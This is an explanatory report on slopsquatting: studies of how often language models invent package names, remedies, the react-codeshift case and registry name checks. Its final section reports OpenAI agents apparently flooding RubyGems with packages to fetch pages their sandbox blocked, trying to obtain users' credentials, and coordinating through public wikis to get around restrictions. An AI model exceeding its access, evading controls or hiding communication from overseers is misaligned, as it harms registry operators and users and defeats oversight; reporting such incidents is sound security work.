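A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities it learned in training. Without a search tool, it can't look anything up. After an install command, it writes whatever is likely to come next. For a common task, that is nearly always a real package, because the name appears many times in the training data. For a rare task, it may be an invented name made of familiar parts. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Ghostbusters* that this kind of training rewards fluent text more directly than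 true text.

Invented package names can look convincing. In an answer reproduced in Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads a nonexistent JavaScript package, @opentelemetry/auto, and on the next line a real one, @opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node.

### The first large study

Security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 coding questions in five languages. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of the names the models repeatedly invented, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months, according to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*.

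Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues followed with a much larger study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial GPT models and 13 open models, which anyone can download. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The other half were coding tasks, each written by an AI model from the description of a popular package. All 16 models answered 19,200 Python prompts and 14 of them also answered 19,200 JavaScript prompts, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

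Code alone does not show which packages it needs, because an import statement names a module, and the module's name can differ from the package's. In Python, for example, "import yaml" loads a module from the package PyYAML. The researchers therefore collected package names in three ways. They took the names in install commands, which appeared in only 7 per cent of the output. They also gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code required. Finally, they showed the model the original task again and asked which packages it would need. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's full list of packages on 10 January 2024.

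The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7 per cent, did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by the GPT models were invented, compared with 21.7 per cent for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent, and the lowest rate among the open models was 13.63 per cent. The widely quoted figure of nearly 20 per cent is high mainly because most of the models in the study were open, many of them small.

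Most invented names were not simple misspellings. Only 13.4 per cent of the Python names were within two single-character changes of a real package name, and nearly half were at least six changes away. Of the Python names, 8.7 per cent belonged to real JavaScript packages, and 0.17 per cent belonged to packages that PyPI had removed.

The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. High temperatures made invented names much more common, and GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8 per cent at the maximum. But restricting the models to their more probable tokens did not reduce the rate. This suggests that invented names often come from the tokens a model rates as likely, rather than from chance picks of unlikely ones.

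A repeat test supports that explanation. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43 per cent of the prompts, in none for 39 per cent, and in some but not all for only 18 per cent.

### Rates in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the names against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as invented if nobody had registered it when the model wrote it, even if someone registered it later.

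| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the prompts.

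These rates are close to those of the GPT models in 2024, but the comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages, while Churilov took names from install commands and import statements. Small differences in method can noticeably change rates this low. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted some correct module names as invented packages, and correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

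DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, but its rate of 4.8 per cent is far below the 2024 average for open models. It is also far larger than any open model in the 2024 study, and size seems to matter more than openness. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Djire, Barr and colleagues tested eight open models small enough to run on modest hardware. The models' rates ranged from 16.1 per cent for Mistral-7b to 47.9 per cent for Qwen-1.5b. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

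The same researchers extended the test to Ruby and Rust, which were harder than Python and JavaScript for most models. Qwen-1.5b invented 63.1 per cent of the Rust packages it named. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) also examines Rust, because earlier studies concentrated on mainstream languages. Djire and colleagues warn that some earlier methods counted modules built into a language, such as Python's math, as invented packages. In their own data, that mistake would have raised the Python rate by up to 9.4 points.

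As of 2026, large models without search tools appear to invent about one in 28 to one in 20 of the packages they name, and small models often invent one in three or more. The large models in Churilov's test are older than Claude Opus 5.5, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable rate.

### Why repetition matters more than the average rate

Suppose two models each invent a package name 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks, a rate of 1 per cent. The first invents 1,000 different names, while the second uses the same name 400 times. An attacker who registers one name can reach only one task with the first model, but 400 with the second.

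The five models Churilov tested invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of those names came up in all five. These shared names were less than 5 per cent of the total but made up 42 per cent of the mentions, because they appeared 26 times each on average and the others only 1.7 times. An attacker who registers one of them can reach users of several companies' models. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81 per cent of the invented names were each invented by only one model.

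The repeat test suggests that an attacker could find the most useful names by asking each question twice and keeping only the names that return. On average, at most 57 per cent of the names would return in any one run, including the 43 per cent that return in every run. At least three quarters of the attacker's list would therefore be names that return every time. The calculation assumes that victims ask the same questions in the same words, and the researchers did not test how often the names return when the questions are reworded. Churilov's whole experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees, so cost would not deter many attackers.

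However, attackers can't register every name. PyPI told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on an earlier, longer list were available under its rules. The security company Socket judged that 12 of the npm names could be registered.

People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, about 1 per cent, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them. Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public from 30 April to 7 November. Only one name on it was registered in that time, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publishing the names.

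The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had used to publish malware, although the registries had already removed those packages.

### Remedies inside the model

Spracklen and colleagues tested three ways to reduce invented package names on two open models. Retrieval searches a database of popular packages and adds the five closest matches to the prompt. Self-refinement prompts the model to check whether each package it named is real and, if the output is no, to generate a new response, up to five times. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on 560,000 responses from the main experiment, after the researchers removed the invented names.

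| | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, no remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| With retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| With self-refinement | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| With fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| With all three | 2.40% | 9.32% |
| Coding problems solved before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Coding problems solved after fine-tuning | 25.3% | 16.4% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to call almost any name valid. Fine-tuning worked best by far, but DeepSeek then solved only half as many problems on a standard coding test. The researchers note that its new score was still close to that of Mistral 7B, another open model, but the drop matters to anyone who chose DeepSeek for its coding ability.

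In tests by Djire and colleagues, retrieval cut the average rate of invented package names across eight models and four languages from 29.7 to 18.1 per cent. It helped most with Ruby and Rust, but it raised the JavaScript rate for seven of the eight models, and by an average of 12.7 points across all eight. The researchers suspect a problem with the npm index or the way they searched it. They also tried several methods that change how the model picks each token. Some of these broke the code. With one, 29 per cent of a DeepSeek model's Rust programs had syntax errors. A model can lower its rate by recommending fewer packages, so the researchers measured separately whether the recommendations were useful.

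Two newer approaches aim to avoid these drawbacks. *LLM Ghostbusters*, co-written by the 2024 study's lead author, describes a training loop that searches for prompts that make a model invent packages. It then raises the probability of the real names in the answers, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps everything else close to the original model. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the loop tries a variation of it. This training cut invented packages by 88 per cent, and the model kept its scores on standard coding tests. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring package names as the model writes them.

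Any remedy that checks names against a registry can be exploited. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the training loop will treat it as valid and may teach the model to suggest it more often. Based on Churilov's figure of 1 per cent, this would probably be rare at present, but an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often.

### Agents that can look a name up

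A coding agent can check whether a package exists by searching the web, querying a registry or trying to install it and reading the error. In *Slopsquatting*, written for the security company Trend Micro in 2025, Park compared such agents with plain models. An AI model wrote 100 web development tasks, and 11 plain models answered them. Park then took the ten tasks that produced the most invented package names and ran them by hand in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Cursor also had live access to current documentation and web search.

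Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many package names as the plain models, and Cursor invented fewer still, though it did invent some. The result is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for the size of the improvement. It covered only ten tasks, which Park chose because the plain models had done badly on them. Some of those bad results would have been due to chance, so the plain models might also have done better on a second try.

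Many of the invented names also came from the tasks. The report includes five examples in which an agent used packages missing from PyPI. Eight of the 11 missing names were based on libraries that the task had told the agent to use. In one example, the task asked for five named libraries and Codex listed them all, but four did not exist. The model that wrote the tasks had presumably made them up. An agent should notice this, but accepting a false name from a user is a different error from inventing one. Djire and colleagues found that small models are also prone to accepting false names. When the prompts included made-up names, the rate of invented packages rose by up to 45 percentage points.

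More recent agents often consult a registry without being told to. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, ran 60 tasks three times each on Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and on OpenCode, another coding agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the Java tasks, Opus checked Maven Central before choosing a version in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek did so in 14. For Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, both agents mostly used install commands that fetch the latest version. For GitHub Actions, which has no such command, both wrote version numbers from memory, and the numbers were outdated every time.

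Sharma and colleagues studied outdated versions rather than invented names, and they based their tasks on the most downloaded packages, which models recall best. Their results therefore show how agents choose packages, but not how often they invent names. They also show that a lookup helps only if the agent accepts the result. DeepSeek sometimes rejected correct version numbers newer than its training data because it treated them as possible manipulation.

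If no one has registered an invented package name, the install command fails and the agent has to try something else. Once an attacker registers the name, the same command succeeds and may run the attacker's code. The researchers' tool, YUL, checks package names before an agent can write them into a project. It blocked a nonexistent Java package that Claude Code had agreed to add, but it would have accepted the name if someone had registered it and the agent had used the latest version.

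Agents are fairly good at noticing suspicious package names. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) found that agents caught bad names far more often than bad sources, such as an untrusted registry in a project's setup instructions.

### From rates to installs

An invented package name does no harm unless someone installs it, and most of these experiments stop well before installation. In the 2024 study, 93 per cent of the output contained no install command, and nobody ran the code. A person reading the code might have noticed the strange package and used something else.

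The prompts also differ from ordinary work. One template in *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls for five libraries suited to a task, which encourages a model to make some up if it can name only two real ones. In Churilov's test, models invented package names roughly twice as often on tasks written by an AI model as on Stack Overflow questions. An agent working on an existing project may not need a new package. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025), Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3 per cent of 26,760 pull requests by agents added a dependency. The share was 2.8 per cent for Python and 0.1 per cent for JavaScript and TypeScript. These were established projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, so agents that start new projects probably add packages more often. An agent can also install a package while it works and leave it out of the final pull request.

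Other errors make the danger look too small. Most studies count a name as real if anyone has registered it, including an attacker. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. A study that only checked whether each name existed would have missed them.

A simple formula shows how these factors combine for one name that an attacker has registered:

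installs = tasks × share naming an invented package × share of those using this name × share installed unchecked

The table compares an older chat model, whose user copies commands by hand, with a current agent that runs them itself. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Chat model, 2024 | Coding agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 20 million |
| Share naming an invented package | 5% | 0.09% |
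| Share of those using this name | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share installed unchecked | 10% | 80% |
| Installs | 20 | 58 |

The 5 per cent is close to the GPT models' average in 2024, although that was a share of packages rather than tasks. The agent's 0.09 per cent is the product of two assumed rates: 3 per cent of tasks add a package, as in Twist and Zhang's Python projects, and 3 per cent of those tasks involve an invented one, as in Churilov's answers. The 0.4 per cent is the average for the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented. The numbers of tasks and the shares installed unchecked are guesses.

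With these numbers, the agent names invented packages at a far lower rate than the chat model, but the attacker still gets almost three times as many installs. The agent would match the chat model's 20 installs at about 7 million tasks, so growth in use can outweigh a large fall in the rate. Such growth is realistic. According to GitHub, the number of pull requests started by agents rose about sixfold between March and September 2026. But nobody has published the number of tasks in which agents install new packages, so it is unclear whether total installs of invented names are rising.

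The result depends just as much on the last two shares. The agent's 58 installs would fall to about four if the attacker had registered one of the less common names from Churilov's test, or if, with the original name, a cooldown or another check left only 5 per cent of the installs unchecked.

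## react-codeshift: an invented package that agents tried to install

On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, published an empty package named react-codeshift on npm. Nobody had published a package with that name before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for running it.

Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces the name to a commit of 17 October 2025 in wshobson/agents, a public collection of instructions for coding agents. The commit added 47 "skills", which are text files with instructions for particular kinds of task. An AI model had written them, apparently without human review. At least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads an npm package if it is missing and then runs it.

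The name react-codeshift combines those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod, that rewrite code automatically. The first is a general tool from Facebook, and the second is for programs that use React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. The instructions also included paths to files inside the invented package, laid out like those of a real one.

Other people then copied the collection. About 100 of the repositories were forks, or copies made through GitHub, that kept the file in its original place. One user had put it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese. So fewer than 237 people were involved, and many of them may never have used these two skills. None of the repositories belonged to a major project. Still, for 89 days anyone could have registered the package name.

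### Who made the downloads

npm's public figures do not show who downloaded a package. npm's *Numeric precision matters* explains that they count every package file the registry successfully delivers, whether to a person, a build server, a mirror or a program that analyses every package. They leave out failed requests, so they do not show how often anyone tried to run react-codeshift before Eriksen registered it.

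The package had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. The first-day downloads probably came from mirrors and security scanners, which Eriksen says normally download a new package 60 to 100 times. Tenable's *ダウンロード数の水増し*, a Japanese-language post about inflated download counts, reports an average of about 136 downloads for each new version of a test package that did nothing.

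Eriksen attributes the other 12 downloads to agents, because downloads of unused placeholder packages normally drop to zero after the first day. npm's explanation that mirrors usually fetch each version once, on the day it appears, partly supports this. In old figures from *download-counts*, a package of npm statistics, 87 per cent of npm packages had no more than one download a day. But a late scanner, an automated build or a person who copied the command would look the same as an agent, and the package was empty, so it had no code to record what had run it.

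Agents probably made some of the 12 downloads, since the known copies of the command were mostly in files written for agents. But all 12 could have come from one user, because an agent that starts in a fresh sandbox each time has to download the package again.

Even a few downloads would matter in an attack, because npx runs the package straight after downloading it. At 2.4 downloads a day, an attacker would have had about 70 chances a month to run code on someone's machine.

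### huggingface-cli, unused-imports and the search for a confirmed attack

Bar Lanyado's harmless test package, huggingface-cli, had 30,000 downloads in three months. Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?* that AI models kept suggesting that name, although the real tool comes in a package called huggingface_hub. Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

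That is about 330 downloads a day, well over 100 times the rate for react-codeshift. But people can make this mistake without AI, because the real package installed a command called huggingface-cli. Lanyado's test shows that an unclaimed name can attract many installs, but not how many of them an AI model caused.

Aikido has found the same problem in ordinary documentation. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes 128 unregistered names that appeared in npx commands in documentation and code. Aikido claimed 14 of them in July 2025 and the rest by January 2026. Three of the names accounted for 79 per cent of the 121,539 downloads that followed. One was openapi-generator-cli, whose real package is @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. It had 3,994 downloads in a week, more than 200 times react-codeshift's later weekly rate. Agents may have made some of these downloads, but the numbers fell over the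 Christmas holidays, which suggests that many depended on people at work.

The npm package unused-imports did contain malware. Its name shortens that of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real tool for finding unneeded code. The malicious package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, some of which may have come from old documentation or from other packages that depended on it. Durnas thinks the package may have been a deliberate slopsquatting attack but says Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended.

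Confirming a slopsquatting attack would require evidence that AI models had invented the package's name before the attacker registered it, that the package was harmful, and that victims installed it because an AI model suggested it. None of the known cases meets all three conditions.

| Package | Models invented the name first | Malware | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| huggingface-cli | Yes | No | More than 30,000 in three months |
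| react-codeshift | Almost certainly | No | About 74 on the first day, then 12 in five days |
| unused-imports | Unknown | Yes | 233 in a week |
| An unnamed npm package in Churilov's study | Yes | Yes | None published |

The last package comes closest. Churilov recorded models inventing its name in April 2026. Someone later published malware under that name, and npm removed it. The attacker may have chosen the name for a reason unrelated to the models, and nobody has reported any victims.

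### Why a spelling filter misses react-codeshift

Registries designed their name checks mainly for typosquatting, which relies on people's typing mistakes. Many of these checks use edit distance (Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another.

A program can calculate it step by step. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first *i* characters of one name and the first *j* characters of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and otherwise:

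D(i, j) = min[D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c]

Here *c* is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they differ.

Suppose a filter rejects any new package name within two edits of a popular one. It would reject "requets", which is one edit (a missing "s") from the popular Python library requests.

React-codeshift and react-codemod share their first ten characters. Turning "shift" into "mod" takes three substitutions and two deletions, so the edit distance is five. The distance to jscodeshift is six, because "react-" has to become "js". The filter therefore accepts react-codeshift. A limit of five would catch it, but would also treat any two names of five letters or fewer as too similar.

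Other invented names are closer to real ones. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one edit away from a registered package, and those 54 made up 58 per cent of the mentions. But the real package may have few users, so a filter that protects only popular names could miss the invented one. Protecting all roughly five million names on npm and PyPI would block many legitimate new projects.

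### How well registries' name checks work

Edit-distance checks also miss many typosquatting attacks. *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages* (jspeed-meyers, 2021) proposed that PyPI reject new names within two edits of its 1,000 most downloaded packages. The rule would have stopped at most 18 of 40 known typosquatting attacks on PyPI, because the other 22 used names more than two edits from their targets.

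A PyPI developer replied that an earlier check had been "far too noisy" even to help investigators choose which names to look at. Python developers like short names, and many of those are within two edits of each other. Another developer suggested a limit of one edit for every five characters, rounded up, with a maximum of three. That would cause fewer false alarms for short names, but react-codeshift would still pass.

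PyPI now automatically flags possible typosquats when someone creates a project. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, one user reported that PyPI had rejected the name mcp-shield as too similar to an existing one but had not blocked "automta", which swaps two letters of a real package's name. In the same thread, a PyPI administrator asked users not to report harmless lookalikes, such as nuumpy, as malware. PyPI leaves most lookalikes alone unless there is a clear sign of abuse, since any package could become harmful later.

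crates.io, the Rust registry, began checking names in November 2023. In almost 18 months the check caught four malicious packages as their publishers uploaded them, according to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open source security. The registry's staff removed all four before anyone used them. This is a small number of catches, but the check has needed little maintenance.

npm also rejects some names that are too similar to existing packages. It refused several that Eriksen tried to claim, including rsbuild and napi, but accepted react-codeshift.

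Checking more than a package's name can greatly reduce false alarms. In *ConfuGuard*, Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025) examined 601 packages that an earlier detector had flagged for their names but that scanners had not identified as malware. They judged 77 per cent to be harmless and the rest to be possible future attacks. Their own tool also checks details such as a package's description, maintainers and version history, which reduced the false-alarm rate to 13 per cent. During the tool's first three months of use at a security company, analysts confirmed that 301 of the packages it flagged were attacks. It takes an average of 6.8 seconds per package, fast enough for a registry to use after an upload.

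### Private packages and invented repositories

Slopsquatting and dependency confusion both exploit package names that people or programs use but nobody has registered publicly. In dependency confusion, these are the names of companies' private packages.

AI models could connect the two attacks. A model may have learned a private package name from leaked code, or from a company that trained it on its own software. If the model suggests that name to outsiders, an attacker could register it without knowing which company uses it. Nobody seems to have documented such an attack. Companies can protect themselves by setting their install tools to fetch private packages only from the private registry.

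Code hosts and marketplaces for agent skills have a similar problem, which Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call "HalluSquatting" in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. When a user asks an agent to clone a repository by its short name alone, the agent has to work out who owns it. The model may invent an owner, and an attacker who controls the resulting address could put harmful instructions there for the agent to follow.

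The researchers tested six models on ten popular repositories from 2025. Without a search tool, the models named the wrong owner or repository 92.4 per cent of the time. For five famous older repositories the rate was 0.9 per cent, probably because the models had seen those in training. Only 27 per cent of the answers for the newer repositories used an owner's name that was free to register, which means many of the errors would have been useless to an attacker.

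In one coding tool, agents named the right repository in 93.4 per cent of runs when they searched the web first and in 0.9 per cent when they didn't. In another test of that tool, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73 per cent of runs and made no mistakes in the 155 runs that produced a usable address. A search can find the correct address for these repositories because they exist, but before January 2026 a search for react-codeshift could at best have found the instructions that contained the mistake.

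The researchers also ran controlled attacks, in which six coding assistants fetched the wrong repository and carried out the test instructions in 20 to 65 per cent of attempts. To protect other users, the researchers published only harmless copies and added the harmful instructions on their own machines. In a separate test, the assistant OpenClaw chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts to install skills. The researchers had picked 14 skills whose names seemed easy to get wrong, so the rate for ordinary skills may be much lower.

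### What people who install packages can do

Checking that a package name exists offers no protection once an attacker has registered it. From 14 January, npx could find react-codeshift and would ask whether to install it. The question shows the package's name and version number, but not who published it or when. Users who see the question often may approve it out of habit, and an agent with permission to install packages may also approve it.

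Durnas recommends checking who published the package and when. A supposedly established tool that appeared last week, with no information about its maintainer, is suspicious. Download counts are less useful, as the weekly downloads of unused-imports show. Checking the publisher and date can also mislead, because a genuine developer's first package can look just as suspicious, and an attacker can publish a harmless package and make it malicious later. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis of 240 malicious npm packages with confusing names, 32 became harmful five or more days after their first release.

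A cooldown makes this kind of waiting less useful to an attacker because it applies to each version separately, so a new version that adds malware is delayed too. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that Composer, the main install tool for PHP, introduced a cooldown in version 2.11. Users can skip it when they need a security fix immediately.

A seven-day cooldown would have blocked react-codeshift on all six days for which Eriksen gave figures. But a cooldown protects users only if someone finds the malware before the period ends, and an invented package with two or three downloads a day has few users who might notice a problem. Scanners can miss the malware too, because some malicious packages contain no harmful code themselves and make npm fetch it from another server during installation. An agent might also respond to a blocked install by turning the cooldown off,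 so a company should enforce it somewhere the agent cannot change, such as its local cache.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project. It stops a routine reinstall from fetching something unexpected, but it does not protect the project when an agent adds a new package, because the install tool adds that package to the lockfile. A one-off npx command can bypass the lockfile. Eriksen therefore recommends npx's "--no-install" option, which runs only packages that are already present. With that option, the copied commands would have failed even after someone registered react-codeshift.

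An approved list is stricter because the company's install tools can fetch only packages that someone has accepted. Any other name fails, whether or not the package exists. But someone has to review each request, and could approve a convincing fake. The review workload may be manageable in established projects, since Twist and Zhang found that few agent pull requests added a dependency. An agent that starts new projects all day would need approvals much more often.

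Turning off install scripts blocks code that a package would run automatically during installation, a common way to steal passwords. It would not stop a malicious react-codeshift, because npx runs the package's main program right after installing it. Keeping passwords and publishing tokens out of the agent's sandbox would limit what that program could steal.

### Reserving invented names

Registries can also block names that AI models often invent, and they already block some. PyPI's existing rules blocked almost two thirds of the Python names on the first list Churilov sent it. npm often keeps a placeholder under a name after removing malware, and 13 of the names the models suggested had one. Four of the shared npm names begin with @ember/, a prefix that belongs to the Ember project, so outsiders cannot register them.

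Developers and companies also reserve names themselves. Veracode's *A PyPI typosquatting campaign post mortem* reports that the developers of torch, a machine learning library, registered the name pytorch, and that the technology company Yandex reserved more than 2,200 names after attacks. An engineer at the software company HashiCorp reserved thousands of likely misspellings on PyPI. IQT's *Bewear Python typosquatting is about more than typos* reports that these were downloaded more than 540,000 times over about two years.

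That total may greatly exaggerate the number of mistakes. If PyPI packages attract 60 to 100 automated downloads each, as npm packages do, 3,000 placeholders would get 180,000 to 300,000 downloads without anyone mistyping a name.

Private reservations are also an awkward long-term solution because their owners have to keep their accounts secure indefinitely. An attacker who takes over one account could publish malware under all of its reserved names. Registries may also find it hard to tell a defensive reservation from an abusive one, and PyPI has a form for reporting people who claim large numbers of names.

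The registry could keep the list and refuse the names without creating any packages. Spira and colleagues suggest that platforms reserve names likely to be invented and redirect users to the real resource. Redirecting would work when there is only one plausible target, but react-codeshift could mean either of two packages. An error message that suggested both would be safer than choosing one automatically.

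ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, told the researchers it was considering reserving risky names and checking for similar ones. GitHub replied that the problem came from AI models and coding tools, and that letting people create repositories under available names was normal behaviour.

A short list could cover many mistakes, because the 104 names shared by Churilov's five models made up 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. But someone would have to check the list carefully. Churilov later removed 26 names from the first list because they were correct module names. The list would also need regular updates for new models, and the registry would have to handle requests from people who wanted a reserved name for a real project. At PyPI, that work would fall to a very small team.

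Publishing a list of reserved names gives attackers little help on the same registry, where they can no longer register those names, but it could point them to names that are still free on other registries. Churilov's accidental publication of available names doesn't show how serious this risk is, partly because people had downloaded the archived list only 20 times. Keeping the list private is a sensible precaution, although attackers can make their own by prompting the models.

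Registries can also find names worth reserving in their logs of failed requests, which record the missing packages that people and programs try to install. Attackers could use these logs too, so registries would have to keep them secure. npm's logs from before 14 January could also show how often anyone tried to run react-codeshift before it existed.

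## RubyGems, May 2026: a registry flooded by OpenAI agents

In May 2026, a large group of agents seems to have used RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, to fetch web pages. The agents published more than 2,000 packages in two days, and Ruby Central, which runs the registry, stopped accepting new users for four days. Everyone who dealt with the flood thought it was an attack by humans. In September, three researchers attributed it to agents that OpenAI was running internally.

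### From the first package to the September report

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) is based mainly on the packages themselves, which were public. The table combines its timeline with the date RubyGems fixed a related security flaw.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | Agents upload the earliest package that the researchers found |
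| 8 May | First package with "oai" in its name |
| 11–12 May | Agents submit more than 2,000 packages |
| 12 May | RubyGems closes registration to new users |
| 13 May | RubyGems reports that the flood has stopped and removes more than 500 packages |
| 16 May | Registration reopens |
| 26–27 May | Agents publish 5 more packages |
| 18 June | Agents upload 83 more packages |
| 9 July | RubyGems fixes a flaw that could expose publishers' credentials |
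| 11 September | Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx publish their report |

Two thousand packages in 48 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but the agents sometimes worked much faster. Some package names end in a number that looks like a Unix timestamp, the count of seconds since the start of 1970. Five of these timestamps fall within 33 seconds of one another, at about 02:24 UTC on 12 May.

Counts of the packages differ widely. RubyGems removed more than 500, a quarter of the number that the researchers say the agents submitted. Some of the gap may come from counting several versions of a package separately, since Socket saw new versions published one after another. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, from the security company Mend.io, describes thousands of accounts uploading tens of thousands of packages. Mend.io published the account while registration was still closed, and sells the monitoring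 product that raised the first alarm. The researchers' figure is probably better, because they had the packages to count.

### What the agents were fetching

Most of the pages the agents targeted were on the websites of Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth councils in London. Socket, which named the campaign GemStuffer, found council calendars, lists of agendas, committee links and similar material about public meetings, all of it publicly available. The agents published packages containing copies of these pages, using RubyGems to store the pages and retrieve them later. They also ran code on RubyDoc.info, a service that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to obtain other users' RubyGems credentials.

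This made little sense as a crime. Socket suggested it might be spam, a trial version of a worm, a deliberate test of how to abuse a registry, or an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage. The last explanation now seems close to correct.

Another incident that month points to a likely reason for such a roundabout method. Agents took over pages on public wikis, including a German one, and OpenAI has confirmed the agents were its own. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes them as working on a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled internet access. Over several weeks they exchanged thousands of messages through the wikis. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the task had a time limit, and the agents used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results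 and share ways around their restrictions.

The RubyGems agents may have had a similar task. Coding agents often need to install packages, so a sandbox that blocks most of the web may still allow connections to a registry. An agent that could reach RubyGems but not Lambeth's website would have a reason to get the page through a package. This is a guess, and Kitts and colleagues say they do not know why the agents chose this approach, because only OpenAI has the record of the models' reasoning.

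### The evidence that they were OpenAI's agents

There is good evidence that an AI model wrote at least some of the packages. Kitts and colleagues ran a sample of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classed them as 100 per cent AI-generated. But a person could have asked a chatbot to write them, and the test doesn't show which company's model was used.

The names point to OpenAI more directly. Hundreds of packages have "oai" in their names, 15 give "oai" as their author, and one lists a contact email address that begins with "openaixyz". Someone who wanted to frame the company could have done this, but a hoaxer would presumably have wanted people to notice, and the public accusation came only four months later. A customer running agents on an OpenAI model is harder to rule out, since those agents might have chosen the same names.

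The case that OpenAI's internal agents were responsible therefore depends on similarities with the wiki incident. The agents that uploaded packages in June were looking for 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Two unrelated groups would be very unlikely to choose the same 49 files by chance, but they might if both were working through the same public benchmark. The match would be conclusive only if nobody outside OpenAI had the tasks.

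This overlap also covers only the 83 packages from June. The agents behind the May flood sought different files, though the researchers call the files very similar in character. Across the whole campaign, 1,397 packages mention Jina's page-reading service, which the wiki agents used heavily. Many packages also mention a standard placeholder web address that the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post. Programmers commonly use both, so neither would be strong evidence without the other similarities. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, still finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing part of the case.

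The timing also fits, since OpenAI's agents were misusing another package service at about the time that unknown agents were misusing RubyGems. The first wiki edit attempt that the researchers have observed was on 11 May, the day the flood began. They say that on 12 May agents posted the first message on a message board they had made inside OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, which stores packages for a company's own use. OpenAI's August technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion confirms that the company's agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May.

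OpenAI's own agents are by far the most likely source. Explaining all the evidence another way would require a customer's agents to account for the names, a shared benchmark to account for the 49 files, and a coincidence of dates. OpenAI could settle the question by searching its logs for the package names.

### What OpenAI and RubyGems have said

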